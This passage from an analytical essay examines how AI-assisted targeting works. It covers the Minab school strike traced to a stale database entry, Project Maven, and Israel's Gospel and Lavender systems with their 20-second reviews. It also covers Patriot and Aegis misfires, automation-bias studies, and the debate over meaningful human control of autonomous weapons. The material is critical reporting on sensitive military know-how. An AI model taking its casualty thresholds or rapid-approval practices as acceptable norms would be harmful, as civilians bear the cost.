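The code came from MIDB, the military's main target database, which dates from the 1980s and follows the same tradition of numbered files as the Bombing Encyclopedia. People still enter much of its data by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that MIDB's replacement is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing faults in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was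 10 or 20 years old.

An entry can stay unchanged for that long because staff don't have to keep checking it. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official explained that specialists designate a building years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but nobody need review it again until someone considers a strike. Even a carefully prepared entry may therefore be wrong by then.

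Yet one analyst did catch the mistake in 2019, noticing the changes at Minab and recording them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the target database, and the note never reached the people who developed targets. According to a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published by Senator Kaine's office, the military nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a target. If so, several later reviews repeated the error without finding the note, as in Belgrade.

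Staff had other opportunities to find the mistake before the missiles were launched.

| Check | What should have happened | What officials and reporters describe |
|---|---|---|
| New imagery | Intelligence officers use recent satellite pictures to update old data | The pictures were seven years old |
| Vetting | Staff test whether the intelligence is accurate | Vetting was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it |
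| No-strike list | Staff keep schools off target lists | Staff knew the list was out of date, and cuts stopped the work of updating it |
| Civilian-harm review | Specialists look at the site for civilians | None of them looked at Minab |
| Last review | Analysts look at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the attack | It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison with older images |

The last row comes from *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), whose sources included former military officials familiar with how the United States chooses targets. They described the school as part of a deliberate target from a list compiled over decades. A reviewer with only a recent photograph would have seen the expected buildings beside a naval base, and would have needed an older photograph to notice that the walls and entrance were new. A search outside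 the classified systems might have been quicker, since Just Security notes that the school had been online for years and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

### Too fast, too few, or too late?

Officials disagree about which failure mattered most. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause and described a common kind of human error. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation in which officials also blamed staff cuts and overreliance on artificial intelligence. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hegseth had made cuts of about 90 per cent to the offices that work to reduce civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Some Central Command staff apparently expected Maven, the targeting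 software, to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

The staff cuts are a plausible cause, but some people who stress them have reasons to do so. Wes Bryant, who told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped work on the no-strike list, used to work in one of the offices that Hegseth reduced. He also said the list was well known to be out of date when he worked there. The cuts therefore removed people who might have corrected an existing fault.

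Speed also explains only part of the mistake. The war's pace shortened the last reviews, but the military had about seven years after the analyst's note to change one entry, and it was not at war with Iran for most of that time. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the delay in publishing the findings was partly due to the number of missteps to examine, which went back years.

A CNN report of July 2026 puts more of the blame on commanders. Three sources said that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this directly contributed to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, people inside the process had identified the general danger, although not necessarily this building, and their superiors chose to accept it. That would be a different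 failure from a lost note, and it would strengthen the argument Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) made in March that relying on outdated intelligence broke the legal duty to take precautions.

The official findings might settle the matter, but the Pentagon has kept them secret. Investigators from outside Central Command submitted them to the command in April, and lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the document until after the November elections. The Pentagon still had not published it by 26 November, according to Newsweek. By contrast, the Pentagon admitted its mistake in the Kabul strike less than three weeks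 afterward.

### The British-led shifts

The best evidence that review can work comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the same campaign as the fifty failed leadership strikes. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of the US Air Force studied how the allied air operations centre handled time-sensitive targets during the invasion. Royal Air Force officers held some of the leading positions there, alongside Americans, and ran some shifts. In *Kill Chain*, Baker treats Fyfe's study as the exception to a long record of failure.

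Fyfe found that American leaders pressed ahead, while British officers reviewed the risks and benefits again before approving an attack. The British also worked under more restrictive rules of engagement. Fyfe described them as reserved and conservative, and credited them with "a very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic process. The shifts they led were slower and had no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage.

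The comparison is weaker than it looks as a measure of how many lives this saved. Nobody assigned targets to shifts at random, so British officers may have handled fewer targets, different targets, or targets at different hours. Such accidents are also rare, so chance might explain the difference. Suppose the British led a third of the shifts and the campaign had three serious incidents, each equally likely to happen on any shift. Even if the two groups were equally careful, the chance that all three would happen on American-led shifts is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30 per cent. With ten incidents, the chance would be under 2 per cent. The size of the effect depends on the number of incidents, which Baker does not give.

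The staff could not always know what damage they had done. If one of the fifty leadership strikes took place on a British-led shift, it might have been recorded as harming no civilians until someone inspected the site. A fair account of the benefits of human review would also need to count the genuine targets that escaped while officers deliberated.

The comparison between shifts may prove little, but Fyfe also reports that on numerous occasions the British officer in charge kept the operation from moving too fast. In these cases review worked as intended, with a person in authority slowing or stopping an attack. Fyfe was an American officer praising allies for restraint that his own colleagues lacked, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It is harder to say whether that restraint came from the officers' temperament or from their stricter rules. The rules would be easier to copy. They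 also give a cautious officer an answer for a superior who asks why an attack has not happened.

Crootof gives some evidence that protecting civilians need not make missions less effective. Experts found that as the rate of civilian harm in special operations missions fell, the success rate rose. Better intelligence could have caused both improvements, so this does not prove that restraint makes missions more successful.

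### Why the checks failed

In Belgrade and Minab, somebody in the American government had the correct information, but the people preparing the strike did not see it. The same thing happened in October 2015, when an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the list into the aircraft's systems. Another reviewer would have helped in these cases only if they had checked a source the others had not.

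Staff also had much clearer duties to estimate collateral damage than to confirm that the target was correct, and vetting before the war with Iran was reportedly optional. In Kabul, nobody was assigned to argue that Ahmadi was just a man running errands. The analyst who telephoned with doubts about the Belgrade target did so voluntarily, and the headquarters had no procedure for handling such doubts.

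The demand for targets made such doubts unwelcome. Clark wanted 2,000 targets, commanders in 2026 wanted a thousand in a day, and in Kabul everyone feared a second bombing. A team could show its superiors a finished target, but an analyst who spent a week removing a bad one could show only a shorter list. Haste made this problem worse but did not have to be present for it to occur, since the Kabul crews had eight hours and the people who maintained the database had years.

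File maintenance suffered most. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress in 1999 that database maintenance, one of the "basic elements" of intelligence work, had suffered because staff were spread thin. Retired General Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. For most of those two decades, drone crews watched individual men for hours or days at a time, and few people had reason to look again at a naval compound in southern Iran.

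## What changed when machines took over steps in the process?

A missile heading for a ship can leave the crew a minute or less to react, too little time for boards, folders or second opinions. Armed forces therefore first let machines select and attack targets in air defence, at the end of the kill chain. Software that finds targets and helps put them on lists came decades later.

### Air defence

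Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships, entered service in 1983. Its radar can track more than a hundred objects, and its computers rank them by threat and guide missiles towards them. Crews write "doctrine statements" in advance, which are rules for how the system treats anything with a given speed, height, heading and identification signal. In its most automatic setting, Aegis fires at anything that meets the rules unless somebody stops it. The US Army's Patriot, which defends places on land against aircraft and missiles, has one setting in which an operator approves each launch and another in which the computer launches unless an operator intervenes.

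On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly and recorded it climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but sailors in the control room reported a fighter descending towards them. The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed this largely to stress and to sailors fitting the data to an attack they already expected. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The equipment made the mistake easier because its large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

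On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer wrongly classified a returning British Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

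On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American navy fighter and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that units had put their launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown, so that no missile could launch without a deliberate order. When the screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired.

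The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot had engaged and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. A computer that mistook only one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile would mark about four friendly aircraft as targets. Crews were supposed to catch such errors, but the board found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had taught crews to trust it. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds.

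Having a person at the controls did not prevent either mistake. The Vincennes crew would have done better to believe its computer, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted its computer too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army and Navy and finds that how they trained and organised their crews mattered as much as the technology. But air defence is relatively easy to supervise. Few civilian objects fly like a missile, so crews could write narrow rules, and they usually faced only a handful of threats at a time.

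### Project Maven

The American military next automated steps at the other end of the chain, where analysts look for targets. By 2017 drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the early work, said that thousands of analysts were spending 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, signed the memo that created Project Maven to apply machine learning to the problem. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

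Maven's software detects possible targets and manages the workflow for attacking them. Computer-vision programs, trained on labelled images, search drone and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a vehicle, a building or a person of interest. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by an American research institute, describes a single map that combined 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024. A user selects a detected object, and the program ranks the available aircraft or guns by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. According to *Kill Chain*, three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection, which then moves through columns for each stage of approval, like a task on an office planning board.

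Before Maven, staff copied information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. Maven added language models in late 2024, mainly to summarise documents, answer questions and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Its use then spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported five times as many by September 2026.

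It is harder to find out how well the detections work in war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, describes a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The men inside were farm labourers going home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim. Maven could not detect why the men were on that road, but once it had drawn a box around them, somebody had to decide within minutes whether to attack.

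Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military began using Maven in December 2017, and found more civilian harm afterward and no evidence that Maven had reduced it. This does not show that the software caused the increase, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and the military does not disclose which strikes used Maven.

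### A thousand decisions an hour

The best-known evidence of Maven's effect comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. Units practised every step from finding a target to firing live rounds at it. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 cell for time-critical targets in Iraq, which had used more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed the soldiers and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023.

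The comparison is good evidence that the software saves labour, but it does not show whether the smaller team chose targets as well as the larger one. An exercise uses practice targets, with no civilians nearby and correct answers the organisers already know. The corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The benchmark process was also fast but inaccurate, as it came from the campaign in which all fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders missed the men they were meant to kill. Exercises did reveal some faults. Soldiers noticed that one detection program got worse when the weather changed, and developers improved it.

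Army leaders then set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. As *Kill Chain* points out, a team of 20 working in parallel would have 72 seconds for each decision. If two people had to look at every target, each pair would have 36 seconds. If only two officers had the authority to approve targets, each would have 7.2 seconds. At the same pace, the 2,000 people of 2003 would have had two hours per decision.

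The goal is less extreme than it sounds, because the decisions include dismissing targets, and a person can dismiss a burnt-out lorry in a second or two. Many decisions would also concern tanks and guns on an open battlefield. But the average leaves little time for hard cases. If 100 of the 1,000 decisions took ten minutes each, they would use 1,000 of the 1,200 working minutes that a team of 20 has in an hour, leaving about 13 seconds for each of the other 900.

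Maven also supported the 1,000 or more strikes on the first day of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system. That comparison may overstate Maven's effect, since American and British forces launched hundreds of cruise missiles and flew hundreds of strike missions on 21 March 2003 alone. Staff had also prepared many of the Iranian targets years earlier, including the school at Minab, so the software didn't find them. CSIS adds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it provides measurements only of speed.

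### From a hand-built target bank to the Gospel

Israel automated the nomination of targets on a larger scale. Before the war in Gaza, its intelligence officers built a "target bank" largely by hand. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, estimated in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. The Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack, could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is at least 50 times as fast. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, described an even larger increase, from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, half of which the military attacked.

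The military had used such tools during the eleven days of fighting in May 2021, which officials called Israel's "first AI war", according to a Guardian report quoted by OODA Loop. Demand was far greater after the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that Israel had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

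By 10 November the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, or one every three and a half minutes, though the rate in the first two days was higher, at 750 a day. The existing bank of targets was enough for the opening strikes, and the new systems mattered because they kept it from running out.

Ben Daniel argues that software let Israel's leaders kill on a scale they already wanted, and made each strike look like a separate, legally defensible decision. The pace supports part of this argument. But nobody outside the military knows how many of the 15,000 targets came from the Gospel, and the cabinet exchange suggests that Netanyahu was ready to bomb without a list. The rules on civilian deaths changed at the same time, so the published figures can't separate the effect of the software from that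 of the orders.

### Lavender

The fullest account of Lavender, a program that marked people, is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war. They said the program looked for characteristics shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Fortune (2024), it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its training data included some civil defence workers. It marked as many as 37,000 people at one point. Officers could lengthen the list by lowering the minimum score.

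According to the Israeli news site Ynet, intelligence staff checked a random sample and concluded that Lavender was right 90 per cent of the time, and the military then approved its wide use. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people whom the military itself would have considered mistakes. Some had only a loose connection to an armed group or none at all.

The officers said that during the first weeks they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had marked someone. One spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

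Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the men and alerted officers when the men entered their family homes, where the air force bombed many of them at night. The officers said the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior operative, up from none previously, and more than 100 to kill a senior commander. An American cutoff value decided only who had to approve a strike, but these limits, as the officers described them, gave standing permission for strikes on a whole class of people.

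### The denials and the later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account, telling the Guardian that it uses no artificial intelligence system to identify operatives or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess expected civilian harm for each strike, not by category.

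Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between rules and practice. A directive can require an independent check while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. A database that cross-references sources can also produce scores. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF did not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. But the IDF's denial that any system predicts who is a militant directly contradicts the officers' accounts. Abraham also published slides from a 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool for finding unknown members of armed groups. The slides make that denial hard to believe, but they don't show how carefully anyone checked the tool's results.

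More testimony appeared in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. According to The National (2026), one soldier says "Twenty Naza became a benchmark" and remembers approval for a strike expected to kill 500 civilians. A man who helped develop Lavender says he felt uncomfortable about it. The film adds witnesses, but it is not a fully separate source because the directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations.

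The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. On 1 October it issued a detailed rebuttal, denying that it had approved a strike risking 500 civilian deaths or let AI select targets (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*). The witnesses' anonymity weakens their accounts, and the claim about 500 deaths rests on one man's memory. The evidence for quick reviews and fixed limits is stronger because several officers described them. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing its review logs, which would show how long each approval took and how often anyone refused.

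### How people treat a machine's advice

Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily automation bias. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested it with a simulated drone. Participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall whether one of them was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could then change their answer. When it disagreed, they usually did, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and the pictures flashed by so fast that it was reasonable for them to doubt their memory.

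Experts in other fields defer to machines less often, but they still do it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent and the others 85 per cent, although all of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their results overall, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice made them abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

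The design of the task matters too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review a program's suggestions for labelling images. Those who had to correct any suggestion they rejected accepted more wrong ones. Rejecting a suggestion also takes more effort in targeting offices, where an officer can approve a target with a click but may have to explain an objection to a superior who wants more targets.

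Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that deference also depends on experience. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a program or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This is a reason to expect training to help, though the doctors' course did not protect them.

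None of these experiments reproduces a strike cell, where reviewers work for months and the consequences are real. But they may understate the problem in one respect, because participants usually had information of their own to check the advice against, such as a remembered picture or a patient's symptoms. An officer who checks only whether a marked person is male has almost no basis for disagreeing.

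### Volume, time and reviewers

The published figures allow a rough comparison of how much human time went into each decision.

| Process | People | Pace | Human time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli target bank, by hand (Mimran's estimate) | 20 officers | 50–100 targets in 300 days | 60–120 working days |
| Maven's goal, with the 2003 staff | 2,000 | 1,000 decisions an hour | 2 hours |
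| Maven's goal, with the exercise team | 20 | 1,000 decisions an hour | 72 seconds |
| Lavender, by one officer's account | 1 reviewer | Not given | About 20 seconds |

The rows measure different work. The first covers building a target from nothing, while the last covers only the final check on a name that a program has already produced. The fall in time is far too large for that difference alone to explain. Automation shortened the collecting and sorting, and armed forces also shortened the judging, though the software did not require it.

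If analysts spent only 3 per cent of their time on analysis, as Cukor's figures suggest, a machine that did all the gathering would let them think about each target 33 times as long or handle 33 times as many. The army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour and Israel's 430 strikes a day both reflect the second option. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting might now move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

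Formal approval changed much less. A commander or an authorised officer still approves a strike prepared with Maven, and the IDF says that people make its decisions too. Even the officers who described themselves as a rubber stamp still had to give their approval. But an officer who has 20 seconds and sees only the program's result cannot examine a target as thoroughly as one who had a folder on it and an afternoon to read it, even though both give the same formal approval.

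The record gives little reason to think the extra volume of targets helped to win wars. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* that armed forces confuse efficiency with effectiveness, noting that industrial-scale targeting in Afghanistan did not stop the Taliban from retaking the country. Nearly every published measure of these systems counts targets, minutes or staff. Their criticism would be easier to answer if armed forces also published how many targets turned out to match the description in their files.

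## Do these older practices meet the standard of meaningful human control?

Campaigners proposed meaningful human control as a test for autonomous weapons, but it can also apply to bombing raids and drone strikes. Whether these practices pass depends on what the standard requires and where in the process people must exercise control.

### What the standard requires

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and wanted people to have such control over each individual attack. A paper it wrote for diplomats that year set out three elements. The people planning and launching an attack need enough information about the area, the weapon's effects and the reason for proposing a particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

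The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars, published a stricter version in 2014. It requires commanders to be fully aware of the target area and able to notice changes there, to have time to think about the target and the likely harm, and to have a way to stop the attack quickly. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for a Washington think tank in 2015, proposed a less demanding version. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge that the attack is lawful, and to be trained on a properly tested weapon. It does not require a way to stop the weapon after launch, which operators also lack with bullets and unguided bombs.

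Together, these versions require that someone know what the target is and what surrounds it, have time to judge whether to attack, be able to stop the attack, and be accountable for the result. They do not specify who must meet these requirements. When Ekelhof wrote in 2018, states also had not agreed whether people should control the weapon, its functions of selecting and attacking targets, or each attack.

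### Control across the targeting cycle

Ekelhof thinks most participants in the debate are wrong to look for control at the moment a weapon fires. Diplomats call selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon, but in NATO practice people select targets long before anyone releases a weapon. The pilot who bombs an ammunition depot has less say in choosing it than the member states, analysts, board and commander who put it on the target list. Yet that pilot would satisfy a rule that only required a person to release the weapon, even without knowing why the depot was on the list.

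For the same reason, Ekelhof worries about software that is not a weapon. A program can select the images an analyst sees or label a man a combatant, and so largely determine who will die even though a person still approves every strike. Ekelhof therefore wants diplomats to discuss autonomous targeting, not only autonomous weapons. She adds that the same software could increase human control if it gave people a better picture of the situation. Her worry was largely a forecast in 2018, but the Israeli officers who said they checked only whether a person marked by Lavender was male were describing the same danger.

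She leaves air defence systems such as Patriot out of her argument because no elaborate process comes before a shot in self-defence. Crews have control only through the rules they set in advance and in the minute before firing.

Roorda also looks at the whole process but singles out one decision in it, the last point at which a person can still affect the outcome. This point comes at launch for a machine that hunts tanks on its own, but later for a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. Whoever lets the process go past that point needs to know at least five things:

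1. the situation at the time;
2. how the weapon will behave;
3. how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect;
4. how accurate the intelligence is;
5. what the law and the orders require.

If this person is not convinced that the effects will be lawful, he or she should postpone the attack or cancel it.

Planners can make this judgement easier by restricting the attack. Suppose a civilian lorry that the weapon could mistake for a tank crosses the search area about once every ten hours, at random times. The chance that at least one crosses is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent, during a ten-hour flight, and 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 5 per cent, during a half-hour flight. Searching a smaller area would reduce the chance further. A commander who chooses the half-hour flight has limited the danger without choosing any particular tank. But planners can calculate this only if somebody has watched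 the area long enough to know how often lorries cross it.

Roorda draws two conclusions that campaigners reject. The first is that, because the law judges the effects of an attack, a weapon need not be able to tell soldiers from civilians if people use it only where it does not have to make that distinction. The second is that meaningful human control adds nothing to existing law and sound procedure, because the components Horowitz and Scharre give for it apply to every weapon. He also notes that, paradoxically, commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one because they find it harder to predict.

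### When control belongs to nobody

When control is spread over hundreds of people, perhaps no single person has it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. McNeal's unease about kill lists and Henry Nash's memories of nuclear targeting both concerned this problem.

An organisation can satisfy all four requirements while no single person satisfies more than one or two. Before the Belgrade bombing, State Department officials knew where the Chinese embassy was and commanders could have cancelled the strike, but the commanders never received that information. Spreading control across a process therefore works only if the information reaches whoever can stop the attack, and if that person has to take it into account.

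Ekelhof's own research gives reason to doubt that information passes reliably between military computer systems. A Pentagon official told her that each regional command had its own systems and could build its own tools for them, and that new software was generally incompatible with what the department already had. A year after she published this, the analyst's note about the school at Minab was lost between incompatible systems.

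Roorda's partial answer is that somebody always makes the last decision, so responsibility can start there. Under the NATO doctrine he quotes, that person is judged by what was feasible at the time but is not excused for recklessness, negligence or "willful blindness". However, the last decision-maker usually has only the file to go on, which makes Roorda's fourth item, the accuracy of the intelligence, a problem. If the file is wrong, the approver may have acted reasonably, and so may the analyst who filled it in correctly ten years earlier. Roorda replies, correctly, that doubts about whether anyone will be held to account are not unique to autonomous weapons, but this is also a criticism of the older practices.

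Putting everything in one person's hands does not solve the problem either. The captain of the Vincennes had the radar picture, the authority to fire and clear responsibility for his ship, but too little time to judge.

### Grading five practices

The table below grades five of the historical practices using Ekelhof's generous reading, under which the person who meets a requirement can be anywhere in the process. The grades are judgements, and some are open to argument.

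| Practice | Knows the target and its surroundings | Has time to judge | Can stop the attack | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area raid, 1943 | Partly: planners knew the town, but nothing about the people in a given street | Yes: planners could take days | Yes: commanders could cancel a raid or recall the bombers | Partly: everyone knew who the commander and ministers were, but none of them faced a court |
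| Phoenix listing | No: many files were thin, and most field staff did not know who belonged to the organisation | Partly: months for the file, seconds in an ambush | Partly: officials could free captives, but American advisers saw the names only afterwards | Partly: an official signed each arrest order, but most deaths came in ordinary combat |
| Named drone strike | Yes, if staff have identified the right person | Yes: months for the name, then hours of watching | Yes, until launch | Partly: a file records who approved, but it is secret |
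| Signature strike | No: analysts did not know who the people were | Yes: hours of watching or more | Yes, until launch | No: officials seldom explained particular strikes, even to the families |
| Strike from an old database entry | No: the entry described the site as it had been years before | Partly: years to correct the file, little time at the end | Partly: reviewers could remove the target, but did not have the note that gave the reason | No: the Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab |

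The area raid gets the second-best grades of the five practices, although it is the only one that planners designed to destroy civilians' homes. The commanders who burned Hamburg had plenty of control but did not use it with restraint. Roorda likewise concedes that keeping people in charge does not guarantee lawful conduct. The raid would do worse if "knowing the target" meant knowing that each building hit was a military one, but that is the legal rule of distinction, which a standard of control cannot replace.

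A defender of signature strikes would dispute the "no" in the first column. For the signatures that Heller thought sufficient, such as planning attacks, "yes" would be a fair answer.

Named strikes come closest to meeting the standard, but only if the identification is correct. In the strikes that went wrong, staff had usually identified the wrong person, so many of the cases where control mattered did not meet the standard. When crews were following a SIM card, the identification was always uncertain.

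The strike from an old target entry gets the lowest grade, even though it involved far more reviewers and paperwork than a raid in 1943. The evidence for that row, the last in the table, comes mainly from Minab. Many old entries are still accurate, since an airfield seldom turns into something else. The low grade applies to entries that nobody has checked, and the people who approve the strike may not know which ones those are.

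### The dilemma

By the same standard, an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks for half an hour over a stretch of desert that staff have watched for a week does better than a signature strike and much better than a strike from an unchecked file. The commander knows the area and the type of target but not which tank the weapon will hit, so the first grade is "partly". The commander has ample time to judge before launch, but the power to stop the attack afterwards depends on whether the weapon has a working radio link. The commander can answer for the launch at least as well as the people behind the other strikes can answer for theirs.

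This is a problem for anyone who wants a single test. If the standard requires knowledge of the specific target at the moment of attack, it excludes the tank hunter, but also many signature strikes, strikes from stale entries and probably a good deal of artillery fire. If it accepts those practices because people exercised control earlier, there is no obvious reason to reject the tank hunter. The tank hunter is a favourable example, however, and a weapon that hunted for people in a city would do much worse.

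Campaigners can accept the first result and also condemn the old practices without contradicting themselves. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has also called the boat strikes extrajudicial executions. But this position is politically difficult, because a treaty needs the agreement of governments whose armed forces use such practices.

They can also argue that the older practices failed the standard through neglect, whereas some autonomous weapons would fail it by design. In Kabul, a child appeared on the drone video about two minutes before the launch, so an alert viewer could have stopped the strike. No one can stop a weapon without a radio link once it is searching for a target. This separates such weapons from drone strikes, but less clearly from long-range missiles, which a crew may fire at a set of coordinates without anyone watching the place during the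 flight.

The ICRC offers a way around the dilemma by limiting what an autonomous weapon may attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be an ordinary bus again when the weapon finds it that afternoon, but a tank remains a military object. The school at Minab, once part of a naval base, shows how much such changes in use matter. The rule would allow the tank hunter over the desert and forbid a machine that applied a signature to people. Its weakness is that it covers only autonomous weapons, so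 it would not have protected the school.

On the other side, Roorda thinks meaningful human control should inform the standards that operators must meet, not serve to ban a technology. Russia goes further. According to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), its delegate said that human control was important but that each state should choose the form it takes, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

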